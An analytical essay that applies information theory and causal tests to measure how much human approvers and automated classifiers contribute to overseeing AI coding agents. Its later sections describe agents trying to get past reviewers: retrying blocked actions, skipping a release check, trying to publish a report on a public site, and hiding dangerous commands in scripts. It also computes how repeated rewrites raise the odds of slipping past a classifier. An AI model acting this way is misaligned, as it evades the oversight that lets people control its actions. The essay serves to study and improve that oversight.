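Information theory gives a way to calculate, in bits, how much information a reviewer's approvals and rejections carry about which proposals are bad. The calculation uses only the reviewer's catch rate, the reviewer's false-rejection rate and the base rate of bad proposals.

### What one answer can convey

One bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely, as with a fair coin. An answer you could have predicted conveys less. If a reviewer gives an answer with probability *p*, it carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. For a developer who approves 97% of prompts, each approval carries 0.04 bits and each refusal 5.1 bits. The average over both kinds of answer is the *entropy*:

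0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) + 0.03 × log₂(1/0.03) ≈ 0.19 bits.

| What the reviewer answers | Approval rate | Entropy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plans in Claude Code | 61% | 0.96 bits |
| Permission prompts, March figure | 93% | 0.37 bits |
| Permission prompts, August figure | 97% | 0.19 bits |
| Requests to OpenAI's Auto-review | 99.1% | 0.07 bits |

An answer can't convey more information than its entropy. If its entropy is 0.19 bits, it conveys at most 0.19 bits about whether the command was dangerous, or about anything else. A hundred such answers convey at most 19 bits, the same as 19 coin flips.

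The limit applies only to the yes or no itself. A developer who rejects a proposal and types a reason can convey far more, since picking one of 1,000 equally likely instructions conveys about 10 bits.

### What the answers reveal about danger

Someone who refuses 3% of prompts at random also gives answers with an entropy of 0.19 bits, and those answers reveal nothing about danger. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, give the standard formula:

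*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *P*(*x*,*y*) × log₂ [ *P*(*x*,*y*) / (*P*(*x*) × *P*(*y*)) ].

*X* is the reviewer's answer, and *Y* is whether the command is dangerous. Each term compares how often a combination of the two occurs with how often it would occur if they were unrelated.

Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts overall, and Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a person with both rates saw 10,000 prompts, 1% of them dangerous, they would stop about 14 of the 100 dangerous commands and refuse about 286 harmless ones.

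| | Prompts | Prompts if unrelated | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, refused | 13.6 | 3 | +0.0030 bits |
| Dangerous, approved | 86.4 | 97 | −0.0014 bits |
| Harmless, refused | 286.4 | 297 | −0.0015 bits |
| Harmless, approved | 9,613.6 | 9,603 | +0.0015 bits |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0016 bits |

Each answer the person gives carries, on average, about 0.0016 bits of information about whether the command is dangerous. That is about 2% of the 0.081 bits that knowing for certain would provide, which is the entropy of a 1% chance. A refusal raises the chance that the command is dangerous from 1% to 4.5%, and an approval lowers it only to 0.9%.

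Given the same prompts, an automated reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous commands and wrongly rejects 0.4% of harmless ones would stop 89 dangerous commands and about 40 harmless ones, approving 98.7% of the total. Each answer would convey an average of 0.057 bits, about 37 times as much as the person's. A command it refused would have a 69% chance of being dangerous, compared with 0.1% for one it approved.

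The next table adds three reviewers for comparison. One has the catch rate (59.6%) and false-rejection rate (about 6%) from Yan's study.

| Reviewer | Approves | Dangerous refused | Harmless refused | Entropy | Information about danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 3% at random | 97.0% | 3 | 297 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Person in the main example | 97.0% | 14 | 286 | 0.19 | 0.0016 |
| Person with Yan's rates | 93.5% | 60 | 594 | 0.35 | 0.014 |
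| Automated reviewer | 98.7% | 89 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.057 |
| Perfect reviewer | 99.0% | 100 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.081 |

A reviewer who approves more commands can therefore provide far more information. The perfect reviewer has the highest approval rate in the table because only 1% of the commands should be refused. The person with Yan's rates catches more than four times as many dangerous commands as the person in the main example, but those correct refusals are mixed in with 594 needless ones.

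### How much the assumptions matter

The inputs come from different populations. The 3% comes from Claude Code's ordinary users and the 13.6% from hired testers who had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic measured the 89% in the summer on the testers' dangerous commands, and the 0.4% in March on its employees' ordinary actions, with an older version of the classifier. The 1% base rate is invented.

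The automated reviewer's decisions carry much more information than the person's, even with fairly large changes to the reviewer's figures. With the 83% catch rate from the March test, its decisions carry 0.052 bits. If it also refused 3% of harmless commands, they would carry 0.034 bits, still more than 20 times the person's figure.

Changing the base rate greatly changes the amounts of information but not their order. The next table keeps each reviewer's catch rate and false-rejection rate fixed.

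| Dangerous prompts | Information available | Person | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 0.00016 (1.4%) | 0.0065 (57%) |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 0.0016 (1.9%) | 0.057 (71%) |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.013 (2.8%) | 0.36 (77%) |

Fixed rates are a simplification, since people miss a larger share of bad cases when those cases are rare. Yan's participants, for instance, were each shown 18 actions, 7 of which involved overreach. At that rate, their answers conveyed about 0.26 bits of the 0.96 available, but they would not necessarily catch 60% of bad cases if only 1% of cases were bad.

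Small changes in the catch rate matter most when it is already close to the false-rejection rate. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts. With a false-rejection rate of 2.9% throughout, the information falls from 0.0024 bits to about 0.0001. That is a drop of about 96%, compared with 70% for the catch rate, because someone who refuses 5% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones is barely telling them apart.

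The same arithmetic can also put an upper limit on the share of requests that are bad. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review approves 99.1% of real requests and catches 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. If both figures held for the same requests, fewer than 1% of them could be overeager, because catching 90.3% of a larger share would mean refusing more than the 0.9% that Auto-review refuses.

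### Refusals that have nothing to do with danger

In the main example, the person's 286 other refusals count as mistakes, which is probably unfair. A developer may refuse a harmless command because it installs a library the team has decided against, or because it runs twenty minutes of tests before the work is finished. The agent can learn something useful about the work from these refusals, but they count as noise in a measure of danger.

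Suppose the developer doesn't want 250 of the 9,900 harmless commands and refuses 200 of those 250. That leaves about 86 refusals of good commands. The automated reviewer has no information about these preferences, so it refuses 0.4% of the unwanted commands, or one of the 250.

| What the answers are about | Information available | Person | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the command is dangerous | 0.081 bits | 0.0016 | 0.057 |
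| Whether the command is dangerous or unwanted | 0.22 bits | 0.089 | 0.034 |

The person now conveys more than twice as much information as the automated reviewer, although both give the same answers as before. Anthropic hasn't published how many refusals express preferences, so the figure of 200 could be far off. But in its study of interruptions, users most often stepped in to correct Claude or supply missing context, and they probably refuse some commands for the same reason.

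The automated reviewer can take account of a user's preferences, but only those the user has written down. A developer who never mentioned the banned library can still reject it at the approval prompt.

### Information and causal effect

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, and mutual information measures how much the answer reveals about whether the proposal is bad. Neither measures the answer's effects. For example, the random reviewer's answers carry no information about whether a command is dangerous, but they still stop 300 commands.

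The difference is clearer with a fixed rule, such as a filter that refuses any command to delete the home directory and approves everything else. If 10 of the 100 dangerous commands are of this kind, the filter approves 99.9% of prompts. Someone who sees only its answers learns about 0.007 bits per prompt about whether the command is dangerous, four times what they would learn from the person in the main example. Someone who can read the command learns nothing from the filter's answer, because the command already determines it. Without the filter, though, those 10 commands would run and delete ten home directories.

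Janzing and colleagues use the same kind of case to argue against measuring causal strength by conditional information (what one variable reveals once another is known). If one variable copies another, it adds no information for someone who knows the original, even when the copy produces the result. They propose instead to cut the connection and calculate how much the distribution of outcomes changes.

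Averages can hide an effect. For example, a hallway light may have a switch at each end, with each switch equally likely to be up or down. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't tell you whether the light is on, even though flipping it always changes the light. Similarly, a reviewer could rescue ten tasks and ruin ten others without changing the total number that succeed, so a fair test has to compare outcomes case by case.

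Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to express a person's share of responsibility in terms of information. Their measure is the fraction of the uncertainty about the system's action that remains once everything the automation did is known. It is 0 if the automation fully determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of the automation.

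They apply this to a simplified weapon system in which the automation classifies each object as a target or not and a person always has the final word. The person and the automation see different evidence, and the person combines the two rationally. When the automation is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's share falls below 20%. When it is three times as good, the share is close to zero, because the person has little reason to overrule it.

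The person's share rises again if the automation does not reflect their preferences. With automation three times as sensitive as the person, the share is below 10% when both act at similar evidence thresholds, but 40% to 50% when the thresholds differ more than tenfold. This supports the point about unwanted commands, because a person whose preferences the automation lacks can still contribute to the decision, even if the automation is much better at recognising danger.

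The measure doesn't assess how well the person decides. Someone who ignored the automation and flipped a coin would score 1. The measure also gives the same result whether the person must authorise each action or can only stop it, because the model leaves out time and inattention. With real reviewers, the two designs differ greatly, because someone who has stopped paying attention blocks every action if authorisation is required and none if it isn't.

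*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) applies a related ratio to text, dividing the mutual information between a person's input and the AI's output by the total information in the output. If a program contains 5,000 bits and the developer's request accounts for 1,000 of them, the developer contributed 20%. An approval at the end adds almost nothing by this measure, even though the program might never have run without it.

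### The replacement test

A direct way to measure a reviewer's effect is to replace them with someone who always says yes, keep everything else the same, and count the outcomes that change. In the main example, replacing the person would let through 300 commands they had stopped, 14 of them dangerous. Replacing the automated reviewer would let through about 129 commands, 89 of them dangerous, so the automated reviewer prevents more harm than the person even though it changes fewer outcomes.

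The effect of replacing a reviewer with one that always says yes depends on what other safeguards are in place. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 143 dangerous commands. If they had always said yes, all 143 would have run with no other check in place, but only 6 would have run if auto mode had also been checking. Replacing auto mode in the same way would have let through 937 commands if it worked alone and 800 if the testers were also checking.

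Both reviewers had refused the remaining 137 commands. If only one were replaced, the other would still stop them, so the test counts them for neither reviewer, even though replacing both would let all 137 through. A company using the test to decide which safeguard to drop would therefore have to rerun it after each removal. The counts also assume that neither reviewer behaves differently because of the other, but people may well read less carefully when they know a classifier is also checking.

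Stopping a command doesn't always change how the task ends, because the agent may recover, give up or do the same thing another way. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a simulated online shop where the consequences can be followed to the end. An AI agent handles refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a supervisor model either allows the action or replaces it with one of its own. The supervisor can intervene once per run and isn't told whether the run will fail.

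To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restore the shop to its exact state before that step, carry out the supervisor's action and let the original agent continue. They do this five times, then repeat the process with the agent's own action, which a supervisor who always said yes would have allowed. If the agent succeeds in three of five runs with the intervention and one of five without it, the supervisor earns 40 points, minus 5 for interrupting. Without the second set of runs, the supervisor would also get credit for the success the agent would have had anyway.

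The study tested five supervisors on 87 runs. Of these, 25 were going to succeed, so a supervisor could do damage by intervening. An unnecessary intervention that made no difference lost only the 5 points. The two best supervisors' results were too close to rank, and one of the two was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model.

GPT-6.1 Sol did worst as a live supervisor, although it was among the best at diagnosing failed runs afterwards. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower at preventing failures than at explaining them, a gap too large to be chance. A reviewer's ability to recognise a mistake in hindsight is therefore weak evidence that they would have stopped it in time.

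These supervisors were models, and they could replace a bad action with a better one, which a plain refusal doesn't do. Canale and Soulis also kept only runs that ended the same way in nearly every replay, so effects would be harder to detect in ordinary work. The test also needs an environment that can be restored exactly. A team could run it on copies of a project, but not on actions that can't be undone, such as sending a real email.

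### Weighting by stakes

A measure in bits counts all dangerous commands equally. In Anthropic's study of flagged sessions, a model graded harm from 0, for a fully reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Harm graded 10 may be thousands of times worse than harm graded 1, so the grades have to be converted into amounts of harm before anyone can add them up.

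Suppose that 95 of the 100 dangerous commands would each waste an hour and the other five would each waste 1,000 hours. Two reviewers each catch 14 dangerous commands and refuse 286 harmless ones, and each needless refusal wastes two minutes.

| | Caught | Hours saved | Hours lost to needless refusals | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 14 minor | 14 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Second reviewer | 10 minor, 4 severe | 4,010 | 9.5 | about 4,000 |

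Their approval rates, catch rates and bits of information are identical, but the second is worth nearly 900 times as much. With only five severe commands among 10,000 prompts, the difference would be almost impossible to see in a log. A team that cares mainly about preventing disasters should deliberately include severe commands when it tests its reviewers.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of information as the payoff a perfectly rational decision-maker could get with it, minus the payoff the same decision-maker could get without it. Under this definition, information that never changes the best decision has no value, even if it contains many bits.

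The person in the main example can fall into that category. If running a dangerous command is ten times as bad as refusing a safe one, blocking is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is above about 9%. When this person refuses a command, the chance that it is dangerous is 4.5%, so a rational decision-maker would run it anyway, and the 0.0016 bits are worth nothing. If running a dangerous command is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 2%, and the refusals are worth obeying.

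### Where a person adds most

A reviewer who has little information overall may still be useful on particular cases. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal and colleagues worked out which cases to give to people by measuring human accuracy at each level of AI confidence. They showed 1,501 people 30 statements each, with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They had calibrated these probabilities, so about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true.

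Someone who follows the AI is therefore right 80% of the time when its probability is 80%, and half the time when it is 50%. People did better than this only when the AI's probability was between 33% and 69%. At 50%, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range they did worse than if they had followed the AI, mostly because they trusted their own information too much.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested several ways of dividing the work with a new group of people.

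| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 74.7% |
| The same, but people see the AI's probability | 74.9% |

Giving people only the cases the AI was uncertain about worked better than giving them every case. Showing them the AI's probability on those cases made no detectable difference, presumably because an uncertain AI's probability carries little information.

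People add less accuracy when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best division of statements between people and GPT-5.6 Sol with web search would still send 13.9% to people, but would raise accuracy only about 0.4 percentage points above the AI's own 86.4%. Sending every statement to people would lower accuracy to 83.0%. The calculation assumes that people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. Some of the AI's remaining apparent errors aren't errors, since the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 that Agarwal and colleagues checked.

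How much a person can add also depends on whether they know something the AI doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats the overlap between what the person and the AI know as a separate factor from accuracy, so two accurate judges who rely on the same clues add little to each other. Guo and colleagues found that radiologists' reports on chest X-rays added some useful information to the predictions of all five AI models they tried.

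People don't always use the information an AI gives them. In data on spotting faked videos, Guo and colleagues calculated that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the achievable value and people's own decisions about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions before deciding, their decisions contained only about 30%, so they would have done much better by copying the AI.

These results don't apply directly to permission prompts. The fact-checkers had to give their own answer, so they couldn't simply approve a proposal, and every mistake counted the same. If letting a dangerous command through is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, the hardest commands to decide on are those with about a 2% chance of being dangerous, rather than 50%. A team would have to measure its developers' accuracy near that 2% level, which would take many prompts.

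Sending people fewer cases may also help them judge the ones they get. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each case and finds that safety is highest when the system refers only some cases to that person. The best number depends on how quickly the reviewer is assumed to tire, so a team can't use the model to work out how many cases are too many.

The method also works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in March were mistakes about the user's consent. If the classifier was sure of that consent, a system that referred only uncertain cases would not have asked the user.

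## What the approver decides over a whole task

A coding task takes many commands, and when the person rejects one, the agent usually proposes something else. How much the person decides therefore depends on the whole exchange, including what they said before the first approval prompt.

### How small refusal rates add up

If each answer were independent of the others, a developer who approves 97% of prompts would have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of approving 100 in a row. Despite rarely refusing any single prompt, that developer would refuse at least one in about 95% of tasks with 100 prompts.

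| Approval rate | No refusal in 10 prompts | In 40 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% (Claude Code, March) | 48% | 5% | 0.07% |
| 97% (Claude Code, August) | 74% | 30% | 5% |
| 99.1% (OpenAI's Auto-review) | 91% | 70% | 40% |

Most tasks involve fewer than 100 approval prompts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, the user writes about four messages, and each leads to around ten actions on average. Many of those actions only read files, but even if all 40 needed approval, 30% of sessions would contain no refusal at a 97% approval rate.

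The answers probably aren't independent, because developers differ. If half of them never refuse and the other half refuse 6% of prompts, the overall approval rate is still 97%, but about 50% of 100-prompt tasks pass without a refusal. If nine in ten never refuse and the tenth refuses 30% of prompts, that share rises to 90%.

Refusals also cluster within a task. A developer who turns down one way of deleting a folder will probably turn down the next two. If refusals always came in runs of three, a 100-prompt task would contain one run on average, and about 37% of tasks would have no refusals. Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty about how refusals are spread across tasks by publishing the share of sessions with at least one.

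### After a refusal

Suppose an agent knows eight ways to speed up a slow web page, and the developer wants exactly one of them. The agent has no idea which, so it proposes one at random, and that one is wrong.

| The developer's answer | Options left | Information about what they want |
|---|---|---|
| No | 7 | 0.19 bits |
| No, with a reason that rules out five others too | 2 | 2 bits |
| An edit that turns the proposal into the right one | 1 | 3 bits |

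Rejecting a proposal without further instruction rules out one option and leaves the agent to choose the next. A developer who keeps rejecting proposals until the right one comes up still decides which of the eight options is used, after an average of 3.5 rejections. If any of the eight would do, the developer approves the first proposal, so the agent makes the choice.

When a developer rejects an action in Claude Code without comment, they have to write the next message and can use it to steer the agent. When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and, according to Anthropic, an instruction not to work around the block, and then continues. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

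An agent's next proposal can be worse than its last. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. In another, a command to release new software failed a check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Nobody had refused the first attempt in either case, but a refusal without a reason gives an agent about as much information as a failed command does. The agent learns that one approach is unavailable, but not which others are acceptable.

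Every new attempt is also another chance to get past the reviewer. Auto mode's classifier caught 83% of overeager actions in March. If it had an independent 83% chance of catching each version of an action, the agent would get one through before the third block 43% of the time. The figure is probably lower when the agent repeats the same command, because the classifier will tend to make the same decision. It could be higher when the agent rewrites the command. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI monitors Codex for attempts to game its reviewer.

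Claude Code limits these attempts by returning to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The developer's own refusals don't count. Scattered mistakes would hardly ever trigger the limits. At a false-rejection rate of 0.4%, the chance that any particular three consecutive actions would all be blocked by mistake is about 1 in 16 million, and twenty mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 actions. If an agent reaches either limit, it has probably kept trying to do something the classifier blocks, or the classifier has misjudged the whole task.

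The developer then gets the hardest cases, although Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands at ordinary prompts. Developers may pay more attention to a prompt that follows several blocks in a row than to most others.

### Deciding before the first prompt

In its study of sessions, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and judge who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Permission prompts mostly concern execution, where people otherwise decide least.

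These percentages can't be turned into a single share of control. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 30 execution decisions, the person would make 13 of the 40, or about a third, based on the averages. But a simple count treats choosing a database as equal to choosing a programming library, and one planning decision can determine dozens of later commands.

The number of actions an agent takes between messages doesn't show who is in charge either. Claude took about 12 actions per message from users the model rated as experts, compared with five for novices, so precise instructions can lead to a long run of work. But Claude also took about 16 actions per message when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions.

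The user's expertise seems to affect the result. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, meaning there was hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. Anthropic compared sessions in which the work was similar in kind and value, but a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so some of the link may come from how the model made those ratings.

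Choosing one of four equally likely plans conveys two bits. A hundred answers from a developer who approves 97% of prompts convey up to 19 bits, but in the earlier example only about 0.16 of those bits were about danger. The choice of plan may matter more than all hundred answers, because the plan determines most of the later commands. Under the replacement test, swapping the chosen plan for another could change the entire program, while replacing the developer with someone who always says yes would let through about three more commands. If all four plans lead to much the same program, though, choosing between them changes little.

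A rule can have a similar reach. One line in a settings file can deny every change to a database's structure in all later sessions, without ever prompting the developer.

Agents mostly leave it to the user to speak up during a task. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, far less often than users interrupted or pushed back. It asked much more often in Anthropic's own study of autonomy, perhaps because the two groups of users differ.

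Two developers might each approve 100 prompts out of 100. One has written a page of requirements, chosen a plan and forbidden changes to the customer database, and so decided most of what matters before the first prompt. The other has typed "make the site better" and decided almost nothing.

### Can an unused veto shape proposals?

Even the developer who typed "make the site better" may have some influence if the agent avoids proposing things they would refuse. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described a rule of anticipated reactions, in which people adjust their behaviour to how they expect someone with power to respond. If a president never vetoes a bill, the president may be weak, or the legislature may have stopped passing bills the president would veto.

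Constitutions separate proposing from approving much as a permission prompt does. Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, explains that in systems like the American one, only the legislature can pass bills, but bills commonly need the executive's approval to become law. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, uses the term *veto player* for anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. According to Morgenstern (2004), a major reason for having veto players is that decision-makers may not act in the voters' interest, and a veto can stop harmful policies. People want to review an agent's commands for much the same reason.

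How much an unused veto changes a proposal depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose a developer wants to fix a bug by changing about 40 lines, and the agent is inclined to rewrite 200. If a refusal means that the bug stays, the developer might accept anything up to 80 lines, because 80 is as far from 40 as zero is. An agent that knew this would propose 80 lines, and the developer would approve it. The veto would have shortened the rewrite by 120 lines, but the result would still be twice as long as the developer wanted.

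If the developer could easily write a 50-line fix alone, they would refuse anything longer, and the agent would have to keep its proposal to 50 lines. The approval rate is 100% with or without that option. The developer's veto is therefore weak when they can't do the work without the agent, and stronger when they can easily do it themselves.

Approving the 80-line version wouldn't mean the developer liked it. Ganghof (2003) makes a similar point about politics, where someone may go along with a proposal because they lack the power to get a better one or because they have changed their mind.

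An unused veto has an effect only if the agent predicts refusals and adjusts its proposals to them. The agent can't predict what a reviewer will refuse if the refusals are random. If the reviewer is more consistent, the agent could learn what to expect from earlier refusals in the session, from written rules or from its training. A team could test for this by giving an agent the same task twice, telling it once that the reviewer refuses all deletions and once that the reviewer approves everything. If the agent's first proposals are the same both times, the veto isn't affecting them.

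People don't always change what they do when they correctly predict how someone else will react. Foster (2020), in *Anticipating unilateralism*, notes many cases in which an American president said he would act alone if Congress didn't legislate, and Congress still didn't. Its members may have been unable to agree, or content to let the president act.

Accurate prediction can even remove the restraint. Suppose a risky shortcut is worth *g* more to the agent than the safe route if the reviewer allows it, and a refusal costs the agent *c*. With a chance *r* of refusal, the agent does better to take the safe route only if

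*r* × *c* > (1 − *r*) × *g*.

At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, a refusal would deter an agent from trying a shortcut only if the agent lost more than six times what the shortcut would gain. At auto mode's 89%, a loss of about an eighth of the gain would be enough. An agent that correctly predicted that its approver would say yes by reflex would have little reason to hold back.

Whether an agent adjusts to refusals depends partly on its training. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed agents that learn from rewards while a supervisor sometimes changes their actions. Some common learning algorithms ignored the changes completely, while others tried to varying degrees to avoid changes that lowered their reward. Fewer refusals aren't always an improvement, because an agent could raise its approval rate either by proposing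 safer commands or by hiding the same dangerous command in a script that the reviewer won't open.

People's past answers can also affect what happens without any prediction by the agent. Some of the 52 overeager actions that Anthropic used to tune its classifier came from sessions where an employee had said no, so a few dozen judgements inside one company now affect which commands run on other people's machines. In some of the cases the classifier missed, it had treated a person's approval of one action as consent to a similar one later, which the person had not meant to give.

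Neither of Anthropic's articles on auto mode says whether the company trains Claude itself on answers to permission prompts. If it does, Claude's proposals partly reflect how earlier developers answered those prompts, and those developers would deserve more of the credit than the current approver. Replacing the current approver with someone who always says yes wouldn't reveal this influence, because the model would already have learned from the earlier answers.

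### Testing who directs the work

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is usually on the right. If someone changes this so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse learns to go left, its movements count as decisions. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

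A researcher could test an approver in the same way by swapping the keys, so that Enter refuses a command and approving it takes more effort. Developers who want the commands to run will soon switch to the new key. Those who press Enter purely from habit will go from approving nearly everything to refusing nearly everything. The researcher could also leave the keys alone and tell developers that commands now run on the live database instead of a copy. If they start refusing risky commands, their answers depend on the consequences.

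To test the agent, the researcher would change how the person responds and see whether the agent's proposals change. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a human can override an agent's actions. The agent's best policy depends on how the human overrides it, so the agent counts as a decision-maker. They model the human's override only as part of the agent's environment. The human could also count as a decision-maker if the model included the human's own aims, and they acknowledge that the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes.

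The definition also helps with standing permissions. A thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent by itself. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently for such a heater. An allow-rule also can't adapt, but the developer who wrote it deserves credit for its effects to the extent that they would rewrite it if circumstances changed.

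The direction may also come from the person and the model together. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system with two parts, a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor that follows the critic's advice. The critic's only goal is to be accurate and the actor's is to follow the critic, yet together they pursue reward. Similarly, a model that proposes what users tend to approve and a person who approves whatever looks reasonable could take a project in a direction that neither would have chosen alone. The method can't always separate the partners' contributions. When a human and a robot share the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues call incorrect.

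MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score for how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. If a mouse always goes towards the cheese, assuming it wants cheese improves the prediction of each left-or-right choice by one bit. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the improvement is 0.28 bits, and at 50% it is zero.

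The approver's goal here is to let harmless commands run and stop dangerous ones, and both kinds of mistake count as equally bad. If the approver gets a share *q* of the answers right, the score per answer is 1 minus the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability *q*. The table applies this formula to reviewers from the earlier examples.

| Reviewer | Score when 1% of commands are dangerous | Score when half are dangerous |
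|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.92 | 0 |
| Person who catches 13.6% | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Automated reviewer that catches 89% | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Perfect reviewer | 1 | 1 |

When 1% of commands are dangerous, someone who approves everything does better than someone who catches a few of the dangerous ones, because almost all the unread approvals happen to be right. The difference between careful and careless reviewers appears only when the researcher makes dangerous commands common. MacDermott and colleagues measure behaviour under normal conditions and leave a version based on interventions to future work. Such a version would be useful for studying approvers, for example.

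The score also depends on the assumed goal. If letting a dangerous command through is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, approving everything scores only about 0.01, even when 1% of commands are dangerous. If the goal is instead to get every command to run, approving everything scores the full bit. When a decision can't affect the goal, the score is always zero. No answer in Anthropic's experiment could have caused or prevented any damage, so even the testers who refused the dangerous command would score zero on the goal of preventing damage.

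The agent could score higher than the person simply because it had more options to choose from, so comparing their scores would be the wrong way to divide the credit. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options. A hundred yes-or-no answers can score at most 100 bits, while a hundred choices among 1,000 possible commands can score nearly 1,000.

Kenton and colleagues' approach avoids this problem, but MacDermott and colleagues object that it requires someone to label some variables as mechanisms, meaning the rules that determine how other variables behave, and that whether a situation contains an agent can depend on those labels. The approach also doesn't measure degrees of agency, which matters for an approver who reads one prompt in seven.

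The argument for crediting someone who approves nearly everything is that the finished work would have been different if they had wanted something else. A researcher could test this by asking some developers for a login page with passwords and others for one without them, and letting each developer write their own instructions. The pages would almost certainly differ, even if every developer approved everything the AI proposed. The developers would then deserve credit for directing the work, but they would have directed it through their instructions rather than their approvals.

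To find out what the approvals add, the researcher could give the agent the same vague request every time, privately tell half the developers to keep passwords and half to drop them, and let them respond only with yes or no. If the finished pages match what each developer was told, the developers' answers determined the choice. If they don't, the agent made the choice, and someone who always said yes would have ended up with much the same page.

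An approver who changes nothing in this experiment might still have been useful by stopping a command to delete every user's account, but most of Anthropic's testers didn't refuse such a command when it appeared.
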